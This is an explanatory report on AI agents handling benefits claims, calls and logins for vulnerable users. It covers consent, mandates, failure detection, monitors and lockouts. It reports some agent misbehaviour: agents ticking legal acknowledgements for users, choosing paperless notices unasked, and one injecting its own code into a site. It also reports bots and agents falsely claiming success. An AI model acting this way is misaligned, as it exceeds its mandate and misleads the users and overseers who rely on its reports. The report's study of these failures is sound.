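An agent can easily agree by accident to withdraw a user's appeal. An official may offer to settle the dispute informally and ask whether the user still needs the appeal. In SNAP, a state can discuss a dispute with the household or its representative, but under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) the formal hearing must still take place unless the household withdraws its request in writing. An agent told to sort the matter out might take a friendly phone call as success and send the withdrawal. If the money then didn't arrive, it might be too late to appeal again.

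### Assisters, preparers and representatives

Propel's *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?* divides people who help others with official forms into three groups by their legal responsibility. Assisters, such as volunteers who help with tax returns, explain programmes, gather documents and prepare applications, with no legal liability. Preparers, such as professional tax preparers and health insurance brokers, are accountable for what they submit. Representatives act fully in the applicant's place and take on the legal risk of doing so.

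Propel argues that AI agents should start as assisters because they can't incur liability under current US law. This means an agent can't itself be a preparer or representative, but a company could accept a preparer's liability and use an agent to do the work, much as a tax firm is liable for returns that its staff prepare with software. A stronger reason for the assister role is that the person who knows the facts still makes the declaration. An agent that signs and submits a form is no longer assisting, even if its maker calls it an assister.

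Propel is working on a public standard for benefits agents with states, technologists and organisations that help applicants. It has a commercial interest in the result, since it makes an app for SNAP recipients. It proposes four principles to begin with:

1. **Identify and track AI-assisted cases.** The agent shouldn't impersonate the user, and the application should show that an AI helped, if necessary on a cover page. Governments should check whether these cases have unusual rates of denial.
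2. **Assist, don't sign.** The agent should never sign or tick a legal acknowledgement unless the user also sees the full text.
3. **Keep users in control of their accounts.** Users should always have direct access and be able to revoke the agent's.
4. **Let users review what affects their eligibility.** The agent should prepare a filled-in form for the user to check. Users may reasonably skip questions that have no effect on eligibility.

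The second principle requires less than its title suggests. An agent could satisfy it by ticking the box while the text is on the user's screen, even if the user hasn't read it. Agents in Propel's test accepted legal terms on the user's behalf. The tenant has no screen, so the agent would have to read the declaration aloud to her, explain it if she asked, and wait for her answer.

Labeling AI-assisted cases could help an office trace a run of bad applications to one faulty agent, but it could also lead staff to distrust everyone who uses an agent. Propel leaves open whether offices should treat AI-assisted cases like human-assisted ones.

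### What went wrong with Benefit Assist

Propel cites Benefit Assist, a feature Intuit added to its TurboTax program in 2015, as a warning. The feature used people's tax data to check whether they might qualify for SNAP, and sent applications to the states. According to Propel, Intuit did this without coordinating with public agencies and named itself as the applicants' authorized representative. States received faxed forms containing only symbols, the federal government issued emergency guidance, and Intuit shut the system down by 30 January.

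Federal and state documents support much of this account, but not all of it. The main one is *Guidance to State Agencies on processing SNAP Applications Submitted by Intuit (TurboTax)* (2015), a memo from the Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that runs SNAP. The agency learned of Benefit Assist when states began asking about it. In the memo, the agency told states how to handle any forms that contained only symbols and confirmed that Intuit had stopped submitting applications on 30 January.

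The memo doesn't mention Intuit acting as an authorized representative. The Food and Nutrition Service treated the applicants as the signers, because they had written their signatures with a mouse or a finger, and it considered those signatures valid. States had to process every application with a name, an address and a signature. The agency had no legal power to make Intuit change or stop the service.

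The shutdown was also less final than Propel suggests. According to the North Carolina Department of Health and Human Services' *Turbo Tax Applications* (2015), Intuit agreed on 2 February to suspend applications until it had improved the system and the state had reviewed it. Four days later, the state found that the tool was back and sending users to the state's own application website. Its benefit estimates appeared wrong, and some people already on SNAP were applying again to get the amount it showed. Intuit extended the tool to a telephone discount programme in 2016, and that October it worked with the federal health department to release the code for anyone to use.

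If the Food and Nutrition Service was right about the signatures, lack of consent wasn't the main problem. A person could sign in good faith and the state could still receive a page of symbols, with no name or address to reply to. So after the user approves a form, the agent should also check that the institution received a readable copy.

An earlier project by the tax firm H&R Block avoided these problems by doing much less. The California Department of Social Services' *H&R Block Food Stamp Outreach Project* (2005) describes how the firm worked with the Food and Nutrition Service to give customers application forms, contact details and brief instructions. This was safer, but customers had to complete the forms themselves, which many users of an agent can't do.

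### Formal mandates and who answers for mistakes

An institution may refuse to deal with someone acting for the user unless that person has a formal mandate. In SNAP, a household can name an authorized representative in writing. The representative must be an adult who knows the household's circumstances well enough to apply and report changes for it. If the representative causes an overpayment, both they and the adults in the household are responsible for repaying it, although Propel describes representatives as absorbing the legal risk.

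In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions can make someone an appointee for a claimant who can't manage their own benefits because of mental incapacity or severe disability. The appointee signs the claim, reports changes, receives the money and may have to repay an overpayment. An organisation such as a council can also be an appointee. Appointees deal only with benefits, so they have no general power over the claimant's bank account. The tenant wouldn't qualify for an appointee and doesn't need one, because she manages her money well and only has trouble with the website. The council may only want a signed note allowing the adviser to discuss her claim.

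A power of attorney can cover both benefits and banking. In England and Wales, a person with mental capacity can make a lasting power of attorney for property and financial affairs, which must be registered before the attorney can use it. The attorney can then act with that person's agreement, and can continue if the person loses capacity. Banks also offer a simpler third-party mandate, which lets a named person operate an account but ends if the account holder loses capacity.

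Software can't hold any of these mandates. The Mental Capacity Act 2005 restricts the role of attorney to adults and, for financial matters, trust corporations. The other arrangements also depend on a person or organisation that can be held accountable. A council acting as someone's appointee could use an agent to draft forms, but the council would remain responsible for them.

An agent can still commit its user to something without a mandate. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, an "electronic agent" can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what it did. The contract generally binds the agent's user. Commercial terms can add to the user's responsibilities. PYMNTS reports that Grok Bot's users are responsible for complying with the laws on call recording and robocalls, which few of them are likely to know. If a company's agent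 makes a mistake, the user may have a claim against the company, but the benefits office can still demand repayment from her first.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec requires an agent to work within a scope shared with the user. The scope covers which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what money, time and data it may use, and when it must pause for approval. The agent must ask before going beyond the scope, even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest. Every scope has a time limit, after which the agent must stop until the user confirms a new one. In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. The model lists its assumptions, proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit, and asks once before booking anything.

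Under the rules on side effects, the model should choose reversible steps where it can, and prefer those it can reverse itself over those the user would have to reverse. This order particularly suits people with limited digital access. If a user asks the model to delete old promotional emails, for instance, it should offer to archive them instead. Before an irreversible step, it should consider backing up the current state or doing a trial run.

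OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that agents should fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. Filling in details saves the user trouble when the agent is booking a hotel. But on a benefits form, the missing detail may be who lives in the household, and filling it in could cause the harm that the rules on side effects are meant to prevent.

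Under the October text, the model should also say explicitly when it can't carry out an instruction, then continue with the rest if possible. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company revised the Model Spec on 18 August 2026 and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". The main changes it announced don't concern the agent rules.

In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, Askell and Carlsmith generally prefer good judgement to strict rules. They accept that rules make more sense when errors are so severe that predictability becomes critical, which is a good argument for fixed escalation triggers on signatures and withdrawals. They also warn that an unhelpful answer is never automatically safe, and want Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them.

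On long tasks, Claude should look for ways to avoid waiting, such as continuing with other work or keeping its choices reversible. According to the constitution, pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it does, but Claude should still tell users what it can't help with so they can look for help elsewhere. A user who can't check the website herself depends on being told, because if the agent silently skips the declaration page, she will think her claim has been submitted.

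Both companies acknowledge that their models don't always behave as these documents intend.

### When confirming is the hard part

An agent that calls eleven times about one form does little for a woman who turned to it because forms exhaust her. She may be unwell, or afraid of giving a wrong answer, and she may say yes just to end the call. Consent of this kind protects the company that runs the agent more than it protects the user. OpenAI also warns against scopes so narrow that users get into the habit of confirming everything.

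Users can avoid many of these calls by giving the agent standing instructions with clear limits. The tenant could give the agent permission, until this review ends, to ring the council about it, ask for more time, and send her tenancy agreement, pension letter and latest bank statements. She could also tell it not to discuss her savings with her nephew, and to check with her before it mentions her grandson.

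The whole review might then take two conversations with her. In the first, the agent would collect the facts. In the second, it would read back the answers that affect her benefit, followed by the declaration, for her to correct or approve. The adviser could then bring her the form to sign. The agent should ask open questions where it can, because a tired person is more likely to agree wrongly to "You live alone, is that right?" than to give a wrong answer to "Who is staying with you at the moment?"

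A user has to understand her standing instructions and be able to cancel them as easily as she gave them, which for the tenant means by telephone. The instructions also can't cover everything, because the user can't foresee all that will matter. The tenant, for example, mentioned her grandson only in passing when she asked the agent to sort the review out.

Some users can't make the decision even when someone explains it patiently. The agent can't get valid permission from them by contacting them again or asking for a broader instruction, so they need a person or organisation with a formal mandate to decide for them.

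## How can an agent tell that an interaction is failing?

An agent can apply a threshold or a trigger only if it notices that something is going wrong. Interactions with institutions fail in five main ways, and the signs depend on whether the agent is on the phone or in a browser.

| Kind of failure | Signs on the phone | Signs in a browser |
|---|---|---|
| No progress | The same menu comes back, and the agent has learned nothing new. | The page looks the same after a click, or the form returns to its first step. |
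| Refusal | A clerk won't discuss the claim with a third party. | The site rejects a document or blocks a page. |
| Misunderstanding | The answer fits another question, such as how to make a new claim. | The summary page lists a visiting grandson as a lodger. |
| Too little time left | The queue is longer than the office's remaining opening hours. | The earliest appointment falls after the deadline. |
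| Apparent success without a result | The bot says the matter is settled but gives no reference number. | A "saved" message appears, but the document is missing when the agent reopens the page. |

*FEND* (2026), a system that identifies what has answered an outgoing call, treats an organisation's menus, queues and recorded greetings as reasons for the agent to stay on the line, so an unchanged hold message is weak evidence of failure. A menu that repeats after the agent has chosen an option is much stronger evidence.

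A plain refusal is easy to detect, but the agent may treat it as an obstacle and ask again in other words. For example, if a council needs a signed note before it will discuss a claim, a second call without the note will fail too. Misunderstandings are harder to notice because both sides may be satisfied with the conversation. The agent can catch some of them by asking staff to read back what they have recorded.

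A shortage of time is the only one of the five signs that the agent can calculate in advance. If the tenant has ten days and the charity's adviser usually needs three, the agent has to hand over her review by day seven, even if its calls seem to be going well.

### Limits on repetition and time

The simplest detector is a program outside the model that records each action and its result, compares them with earlier ones, and stops the agent after a set number of repeats or minutes. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists the usual limits, including maximum turns, timeouts, retry limits and budgets. Without an effective limit, an agent can loop forever. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a test of voice agents, simulated callers hang up after five unhelpful turns in a row.

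*DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop as a repeated action that returns exactly the same result. Across six models, 59.5% of runs with a loop failed, compared with 33.4% of runs without one. A loop is a useful warning but far from proof of failure, since about four in ten runs with a loop still succeeded. Some of the difference may arise because hard tasks cause both loops and failures.

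Loops became more common when agents summarised their own history to save space. One small model looped in 29.0% of runs with its full history and in 57.3% with summaries. When the researchers deleted the record of the latest action, the model repeated that action 48.8% of the time, compared with 3.3% when they kept it. But loops still occurred in more than half of runs when the summaries listed every past action. It is therefore safer to have a separate program count repeated actions, especially if the agent works on a claim for days.

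Blocking the repeated action doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues tried a program that refused repeats and returned the earlier result, and the model's success rate barely changed (25.3% against 25.1%). An agent that reaches a limit needs to try a different approach or escalate to a person.

Rules that detect exact repeats also miss loops in which the wording changes. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops", in which an agent keeps making a rejected request in new, fluent wording. On the phone, these loops are probably more common than exact repeats, because a language model rarely uses the same sentence twice. A better rule for calls would ignore the wording and count how often the agent returns to the same point without a new fact, such as a date, a name or a reason.

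Agents don't reliably notice when they are repeating a useless action. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) put agents in situations where they had already repeated one several times, in some cases six. Some recognised the pattern and changed course, while others repeated the action without any sign of having noticed.

### The agent's own estimate of success

After each step, the agent can also estimate how likely it is to succeed. Researchers usually score such estimates by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failing run gets a lower estimate than a randomly chosen successful one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

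*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked five models for their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any other signal tested scored above 0.60. The agents often changed direction (at least once in 87% of runs on one set of tasks), so their early confidence often referred to a route they later dropped. Similarly, a phone agent that doubts one menu option may still succeed with the next.

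Li and colleagues recommend waiting for the final estimate and restarting if it is low. That suits research, where a failed attempt wastes only computing time, but an agent can't start over after sending a benefits form.

The best time to ask an agent how likely it is to succeed may also depend on the task. Kaddour and colleagues found that estimates made before starting tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the differences weren't always significant. Asking the agent to look for bugs in its work gave the best-calibrated estimates.

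Agents' estimates of their own success tend to be too high, even late in a task. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models on tasks in physical or simulated spaces. The models' forecasts started at near-complete success and fell as the tasks went on, but were still too high at the end. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found inflated confidence, and concluded that confidence scores can rank cases but need recalibration before they are used as probabilities. A charity could use the raw scores to decide which of its agent's ten open cases an adviser should look at first, but not to estimate how many will succeed.

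Signals from inside the model seem to predict failure earlier. *Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple classifiers trained on models' internal activity could predict failure from the first round of interaction. A charity using a commercial model would not normally have access to this activity.

A more basic problem is that many early predictors can also score well by identifying hard tasks, without being able to tell which attempts will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two programming tasks, one that an agent solved nine times out of ten and another that it solved once out of ten. A predictor that always rates the second task as riskier has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but it can't tell which attempt at either task will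 fail. In comparisons between attempts at the same task, early monitors scored only 0.50 to 0.55, and probes of internal activity were also weak. The signals improved later in the run and were stronger for weaker agents.

They calculate that stopping runs early is worthwhile only once this score reaches about 0.84 to 0.93. That calculation concerns computing budgets, so a weaker signal could be worth acting on when a failure would cost someone her rent. Recognising a hard task is also useful in itself. If reviews involving a change in the household usually go badly, the agent can involve the adviser before its first call to the council.

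### A second model that reads the record

Telephone companies worked on this problem long before language models. In 2000, Marilyn Walker and colleagues at AT&T studied 4,774 calls to an automated system called How May I Help You. They counted a call as problematic if the caller hung up, the system failed at the task or a human listener had to take over. A classifier that predicted problematic calls using only automatic measurements beat the baseline by 7 percentage points after one exchange and by 14 after two.

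Ryuichiro Higashinaka and colleagues organised the Dialogue Breakdown Detection Challenge, first held in the mid-2010s. Competing systems had to judge, after each of a chatbot's turns, whether the user could continue the conversation smoothly. Many people labelled each turn, because annotators often disagreed about what counted as a breakdown. This work focused on the conversation itself, but an agent can have a smooth conversation with an institution without getting anything done for the user.

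*Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a modern version for web agents. After every step, a monitor counts repeated actions, loops and errors in the visible record. It can also prompt the agent ten times for its next action and measure how much the answers differ. A simple statistical model turns these measurements into a risk score, and the run stops if the score passes a cut-off.

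In one run, an agent had to set a date in January 2030. It clicked "Previous Month" twice and later cycled among the same three page elements for fourteen steps. A rule that flags only four identical actions in a row would have missed this cycle. The monitor's risk score passed the cut-off at the first wrong click. Three steps later, the ten sampled answers included seven different things to click.

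Overall, the monitor caught about 44% of failing runs when the researchers let it wrongly stop up to 20% of successful ones. With a limit of 5%, it caught at most about 24%. If 30 of a charity agent's 100 attempts would fail, the monitor at the looser setting would catch about 13 of them and interrupt up to 14 of the other 70. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts an adviser to glance at the record, but not if it ends a call after forty minutes in a queue.

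The labelling of the training data also affected how often the monitor wrongly stopped successful runs. When Pan and colleagues labelled every step of a failed run as failing, the monitor stopped about 90% of successful runs at the standard cut-off. Labelling only the steps from the first serious uncorrected error onwards reduced this to about 28%. A charity that collects its own cases should therefore record how each one ended and, if it failed, where it went wrong.

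*E-valuator* (2025) offers another way to control false alarms. After each step, it applies a statistical test to a second model's scores. The test is designed to flag no more than a chosen share of successful runs, but it may still miss many failures if the scores are uninformative.

### Shaikh's running estimate

Shaikh combines evidence from successive steps into one estimate. The method begins with the agent's usual success rate on similar tasks. Each new sign then changes the odds of success according to how common that sign is in successful and in failing runs:

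new odds = old odds × (frequency in successful runs ÷ frequency in failing runs)

If a sign is three times as common in failing runs as in successful ones, seeing it divides the odds of success by three. These frequencies have to come from past runs with known outcomes.

The agent transfers the task when its estimated chance of success, B, satisfies

B < q − γ/L + (T − t)κ/L.

The first part, q − γ/L, is the earlier threshold for a recipient who may fail, where q is the recipient's chance of success, γ is the penalty for transferring and L is the penalty for a wrong result. The last term raises the threshold to account for a penalty κ on each of the T − t steps left if the agent finishes alone.

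This simple version ignores the value of waiting for more evidence, and in Shaikh's simulation it transferred 62% of cases at the first step. A better schedule works backwards from the last step, comparing a transfer now with the expected loss from continuing and deciding later. In the simulation, its threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 for almost the whole run, then jumped to 0.75 at the end, when no more evidence could arrive.

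The method assumes that the signs are independent of each other given the outcome, that the recipient is equally reliable on every case, and that a transfer is final. The mathematics is sound, but these assumptions often fail. Shaikh also added failing runs that looked like successful ones to the simulation. When these made up 30% of the failures, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help less often.

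In Shaikh's one test on real models, a small coding model could pass any of 257 programming tasks to a larger one. Its running estimate improved from an AUROC of 0.51 at the start to 0.76 at the end. Transferring tasks partway through reached 75% accuracy with about 30% less computing than letting the small model finish before deciding whether to transfer. The test used a fixed threshold, so it did not evaluate the more elaborate schedule.

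The larger model solved 80.9% of all tasks but only 56% of those the smaller one had failed. People probably show the same pattern. An adviser who settles 95% of reviews may settle a much smaller share of those an agent finds difficult, so q should be estimated from difficult cases.

Other parts of the method also change when the agent hands the task to a person instead of a larger model. A larger model answers in seconds, while an adviser may take days or not reply. A person can also answer one question and return the task, which Shaikh's model doesn't allow. On a phone call, the agent often doesn't know how many steps are left. Shaikh's signs are statistics about the model's choice of words. A phone agent would instead need signs such as hearing the same menu again, and enough finished cases to learn what each sign means.

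### A call that circles the same menu

When an institution's bot answers a call, both sides may be language models, which may not get tired or annoyed enough to stop. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) found that many such conversations became repetitive after a while and stayed that way. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), two models assigned to debate school uniforms ended up thanking each other. In another conversation, a Claude model pointed out the pattern and interrupted it, so such loops aren't inevitable. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) reported that agents with access to real email and chat accounts got into conversational loops that wasted resources.

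Suppose the tenant's agent rings the council on the first day to ask for more time. From past calls, the charity estimates a 60% chance that a call like this will succeed. It has also found that a return to the main menu with no new information is three times as common in failing calls as in successful ones. Both numbers are invented.

| Time | What happens | Main menu heard | Estimated chance of success |
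|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | The bot reads out the main menu. | Once | 60% |
| 2:00 | The agent has chosen "benefits" and then "reviews". The bot gives the web address for uploading documents and returns to the main menu. | Twice | 33% |
| 3:30 | The agent has asked in other words for a later deadline. The bot gives the same address and returns to the main menu. | Three times | 14% |

A rule against exact repeats doesn't trigger, because the agent changed its wording. A limit of three visits to the same menu and a threshold of 20% both trigger at 3:30 into the call. The earlier cost rule gives that threshold if a failed call on the first day does 8 units of harm. A twenty-minute time limit would let the call keep looping for another sixteen and a half minutes.

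If the 14% is right, about one in seven of these alarms is false. For example, the bot might pass callers to a clerk after the next unrecognised request. If the agent hangs up and refers the matter to the adviser, it wastes 6 units of effort and waiting, and the tenant loses her chance to speak to the clerk that day. The agent can reduce these losses by staying on the line and asking once for a member of staff while it messages the adviser. If a clerk then answers, the adviser has lost only a minute reading the message.

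The 14% is probably too low, though, because both returns may have the same cause, such as a menu with no option for extensions. In that case the second return adds little evidence, and counting the two as independent makes the agent give up too early. With nine days left, giving up too early is a less serious mistake than repeating the loop every morning as if each call were the first, so the agent should carry its estimate over from one call to the next.

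### When the success is only apparent

A council may tell the agent that it has extended a deadline when it hasn't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer service in which AI agents played the institution's bot. In 45% of failed airline cases and 48% of failed retail cases, the bot claimed to have done something it hadn't. In one case, it reported a $686 refund that did not appear in the airline's database.

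A caller can't easily tell from the conversation that a call is failing. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), simulated callers believed they had reached their goal in 2,072 calls, but 54.2% of those calls failed a check of the account. The bots they called completed the identity check in 99.0% of calls but made the required changes in only 54.8%, so passing the identity check doesn't show that the rest of the call will succeed.

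Users' agents can also mistake a failed task on a website for a completed one. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on websites altered to include slow responses, hidden buttons and false "saved" messages. Depending on the model, 54% to 85% of the runs that agents declared finished had failed. When the site falsely reported success, 70% of runs failed. These sites were deliberately faulty, so the rates on ordinary websites should be lower. People coped better with the faults. Their success rate fell by 10 percentage points on their first attempt, compared with 18 to 28 points for the agents.

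Training may be part of the cause. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) suggests, but does not test, that graders may score a report that admits gaps lower than one that claims to be complete.

Asking another language model to read the transcript helps little. Advani tested five models as judges, none of them recent, and no combination of model and prompt scored above an AUROC of 0.65. The judges tended to rate a conversation as successful if it ended confidently. A simple classifier based on word patterns scored 0.83. When allowed to flag 10% of conversations, it caught 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge, but half its flags were false alarms. Its score also fell to about 0.7 when it was trained on airline cases and tested on retail cases, or the reverse, so a benefits charity would need to train a classifier on its own cases.

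Checking the institution's records is more reliable. In *OpenComputer* (2026), a program that inspected the state of the software agreed with human reviewers on 113 of 120 tasks, while a language model that read the record of each attempt agreed on 95. Advani found that false success made up only 3% of failures in a telecoms setting where the user's side could check the result. This was a single setting with 15 such cases, so other differences may explain the low figure.

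A user's agent can rarely inspect a council's database, but it can check in steps:

1. Before ending the call, ask for a reference number, the new deadline and the name of the team responsible.
2. Later, ring again or reload the page, and ask an open question, such as "What deadline do you have for this review?"
3. Compare the answer with what the tenant needs, and escalate if they differ or if no answer arrives in time for a person to act.

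An agent that asks the same bot again whether a request went through may get the same mistaken assurance. Checking whether an office has logged a document can also raise a false alarm, because logging may take several days. The agent therefore needs to know the usual delay and send papers early enough to leave time for the check.

### Signs from the user

Complaints are a poor sign that an interaction is failing. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, the bots should have handled every task alone, and angry callers succeeded about as often as calm ones (30.4% against 27.8%). But the bots transferred 7.6% of angry callers to a person and only 4.1% of calm ones. An agent that waits for its user to get annoyed before escalating would have a similar bias, and a tenant who dislikes being a nuisance would wait longer for help.

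Some signs of failure are quieter. The user may repeat a question from yesterday, agree to everything, or say that the matter isn't important after all. Each can have an innocent explanation, such as the user being busy, so a single sign should prompt the agent to ask a question rather than hand off to a human. "What are you expecting to happen next?" is better than "Is everything all right?", because a polite person will say yes to the second. If the user's answer doesn't match the record, the agent has found a misunderstanding, possibly its own.

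The tenant also can't see the council's website or read the agent's transcript. If the agent wrongly believes it has sent the council her bank statements, she will believe it too. So the agent should tell her something she can check without a screen, such as that the council's letter confirming the new deadline should arrive by Friday. On Friday it should ring her to ask whether the letter came. It should also ask about any other post, because a warning from the council may reach her before anything changes on the website.

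## How do agents lock users out, and how can they avoid it?

A lockout leaves the user worse off than before, unlike most failed phone calls, because the next person who tries to help can't get in either. Agents can cause lockouts in at least eight ways.

| Route to lockout | How an agent sets it off | Why the user may be stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated failed logins | It retries a password that it misheard. | The reset code goes to an old phone number. |
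| Fraud checks | It signs in from an unfamiliar machine. | The bank asks her to approve the login in an app she doesn't have. |
| Security codes | It requests a code while she is out. | The code lapses before she reads it. |
| Changed contact details | It enters a wrong number or chooses email notices. | Warnings no longer reach her. |
| Expired sessions | It pauses to ask a question, and the site signs it out. | The answers are gone, and signing in again needs another code. |
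| Missed deadlines | It waits for a reply or keeps retrying an upload. | The office has already stopped payment. |
| Duplicate claims | It sees no confirmation and applies again. | Two claims contain different answers. |
| Accounts only the agent can open | It registers with its own mailbox and password. | She can't sign in without the agent. |

### Limits on failed logins

Two sets of rules give exact limits. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the American standards institute, apply to the online services of federal agencies. In them, an authenticator is a password, a code generator or another means of proving who is signing in. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) binds banks and other payment providers, and sets the standards for strong customer authentication, which combines at least two of three things: something the customer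 knows, has or is. Neither text binds the tenant's council, but both show the kind of limits an agent is likely to meet.

| | NIST | EU regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Consecutive failures allowed | At most 100 per authenticator on one account. Agencies may set a lower limit. | At most five within a period that the provider chooses. |
| At the limit | The service disables the authenticator, and the user must register it again. | The provider blocks access, temporarily or permanently. |
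| Warning | Services should show how many attempts remain and how long any wait will last. | The provider must alert the customer before making a block permanent. |
| Recovery | Recovery codes, recovery contacts or a repeated identity check. Services may add other methods. | A secure procedure for regaining use, with no further detail. |
| Accessibility | Services should follow US disability law and allow at least ten attempts at typing a code or password. | The articles on authentication don't mention it. |

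A six-digit code has a million possible values, so a thief has one chance in 10,000 of guessing it in 100 tries, and one in 200,000 in five. NIST chose a limit of 100 to balance that risk against the trouble of recovering an account. Its advice to allow ten attempts isn't binding, so an agency that blocks users after three is within the rules.

The EU limit is hard for agents to work with. When an industry group asked what "a given period of time" meant, the EBA, the EU's banking authority, answered that each provider decides, so an agent can't tell from the regulation whether yesterday's failure still counts. The provider also decides how long a temporary block lasts and when to make it permanent. The regulation also forbids providers to reveal which element was wrong. An agent with the right password and an expired code gets the same rejection as one with the wrong password, and may use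 up the remaining attempts correcting the wrong thing.

Regaining access to a locked account can take longer than a user's deadline allows. At the middle of NIST's three security levels, the user needs two recovery codes obtained by different methods, one code plus an authenticator that still works, or a repeat of the original identity check. A code sent by text or voice call is valid for ten minutes, one sent by email for 24 hours, and one posted within the mainland United States for 21 days. Post suits someone without a smartphone, but waiting for a letter may use up much of a ten-day deadline. NIST also lets services accept recovery contacts, who are trusted people who receive a code for the user and get up to 24 extra hours to pass it on. This would suit a user whose helper visits once a day.

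Since June 2025, the European Accessibility Act has required consumer banks to offer accessible ways of proving identity. The planned Payment Services Regulation goes further by requiring strong authentication to be free, work without a smartphone and suit more vulnerable users, according to the law firm Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published* (2026). Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to none, but Parliament still has to vote. The regulation applies 21 months after it enters into force, so autumn 2028 is about the earliest it could apply.

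### Security codes and fraud checks

NIST gives a user ten minutes to enter a code sent to a separate device, and requesting a new code doesn't reset the count of failed attempts. The charity's agent could in principle call the tenant within that time, but she would have to open the text message on the same phone during the call.

Fraudsters ask people to read security codes aloud over the phone. NIST doesn't count codes that users type in as resistant to phishing, because an impostor can pass them on to the real site. An agent that relays a code does the same thing with the user's permission, and a user who gets used to reading codes to an agent may find it harder to refuse a fraudster.

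When a login needs approval on a phone, an agent that keeps retrying it also sends the user a stream of approval requests. NIST no longer accepts the kind in which users compare two numbers and tap "approve", because attackers sent so many that some users approved one just to stop them.

Fraud checks can stop an agent that has the right password. The European Commission requires payment providers to compare transactions with the customer's normal behaviour and to look for signs of malware during login. A provider may skip strong authentication for a low-risk payment only if it also finds nothing unusual about the device or location. NIST suggests services look at IP address, location, timing and browser details when they limit failed logins. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) expects the new EU rules to require authentication that adapts to each user's behaviour.

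An agent in a remote browser probably looks unusual on most of these measures, because it works from a data centre, uses unfamiliar software and may click at very regular intervals. An agent in the user's own browser looks more normal, but the tenant has no computer to run it on. A charity that signs in for thirty clients from one address could also resemble a thief testing stolen passwords. If so, the users least able to pass an extra check will face it most often.

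An agent shouldn't respond by imitating a person's typing or hiding its location. If the bank notices, the disguise will look like fraud, and the user will have to explain it.

### Lockouts without a failed login

Some of the worst lockouts begin when an agent seems to have filled in a form successfully. Propel's *Can AI Agents Help People Apply for SNAP?* describes an informal test of ChatGPT Agent and Claude Cowork on California's and Florida's application websites. The testers used an invented applicant and didn't submit any applications. They gave the agents a phone number with one digit too many, and both agents entered the first ten digits. Claude had detected the mistake but didn't request clarification. If the application had been real, an office calling to arrange an interview would have reached a stranger or nobody.

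Both agents also chose paperless notices without asking. ChatGPT chose them because they were eco-friendly, while Claude took "paperless" to mean email notifications. For the tenant, who relies on post, the same choice could send the next deadline letter to an inbox she has never opened. This may be more dangerous than a wrong password, because no error message appears.

Time limits make it risky to ask the user questions in the middle of a form. One session in Propel's test had a 15-minute timeout, and the EU regulation requires banks to sign customers out after at most five minutes of inactivity. An agent that pauses to call the user may lose both the form and the login. Agents can also break the page. Claude couldn't operate a drop-down menu on the Florida site, so it inserted its own code, which froze the page, and the testers had to start again.

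After a crash like this, the agent may not know whether the form went through. If it resubmits the form, the office may write to the user about one claim while the agent monitors the other. The tenant could also end up with two claims if the council's bot mistook her review for a new application and her agent followed the bot's instructions. The deadline on her first claim would keep running. Before resubmitting anything, the agent should look for a reference number or ask the office what it has on file.

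Opening a new account is often easier for an agent than recovering the user's old one. If the agent signs up with its own mailbox and a random password, the account works until the subscription to the agent lapses or the charity providing it ends the project. The user then has to recover an account whose reset codes go to a mailbox she can't access. Propel's principle that users stay in control of their accounts requires separate logins for the user and the agent.

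### How banks and benefits offices treat agents in 2026

Banks discourage customers from sharing passwords, partly for legal reasons. The EU regulation requires providers to guard against customers' passwords reaching unauthorised people. In the United States, a customer who gives someone her card or access code is generally liable for that person's transfers until she tells the bank to stop accepting them. Regulation E, which contains this rule, predates AI agents, and it seems unsettled whether an agent counts as a person under it.

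The coming EU rules let payments skip strong authentication if they are merchant-initiated transactions (MITs), which a merchant collects under a standing agreement such as a subscription. In *An agent's purchase is not an MIT*, the payments writer Berryman (2026) reads the Council's text as excluding purchases that an agent makes at the user's request, so they can't skip authentication on that ground. Payments under a standing mandate that the user gives directly to the merchant would still qualify. For a regular bill, the user could set up such a mandate once and keep the agent out of the payment.

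PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. In November the FCA published guidance for firms. Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned with agents that move money, arrange borrowing or invest. Firms have to work out which of these activities need authorisation.

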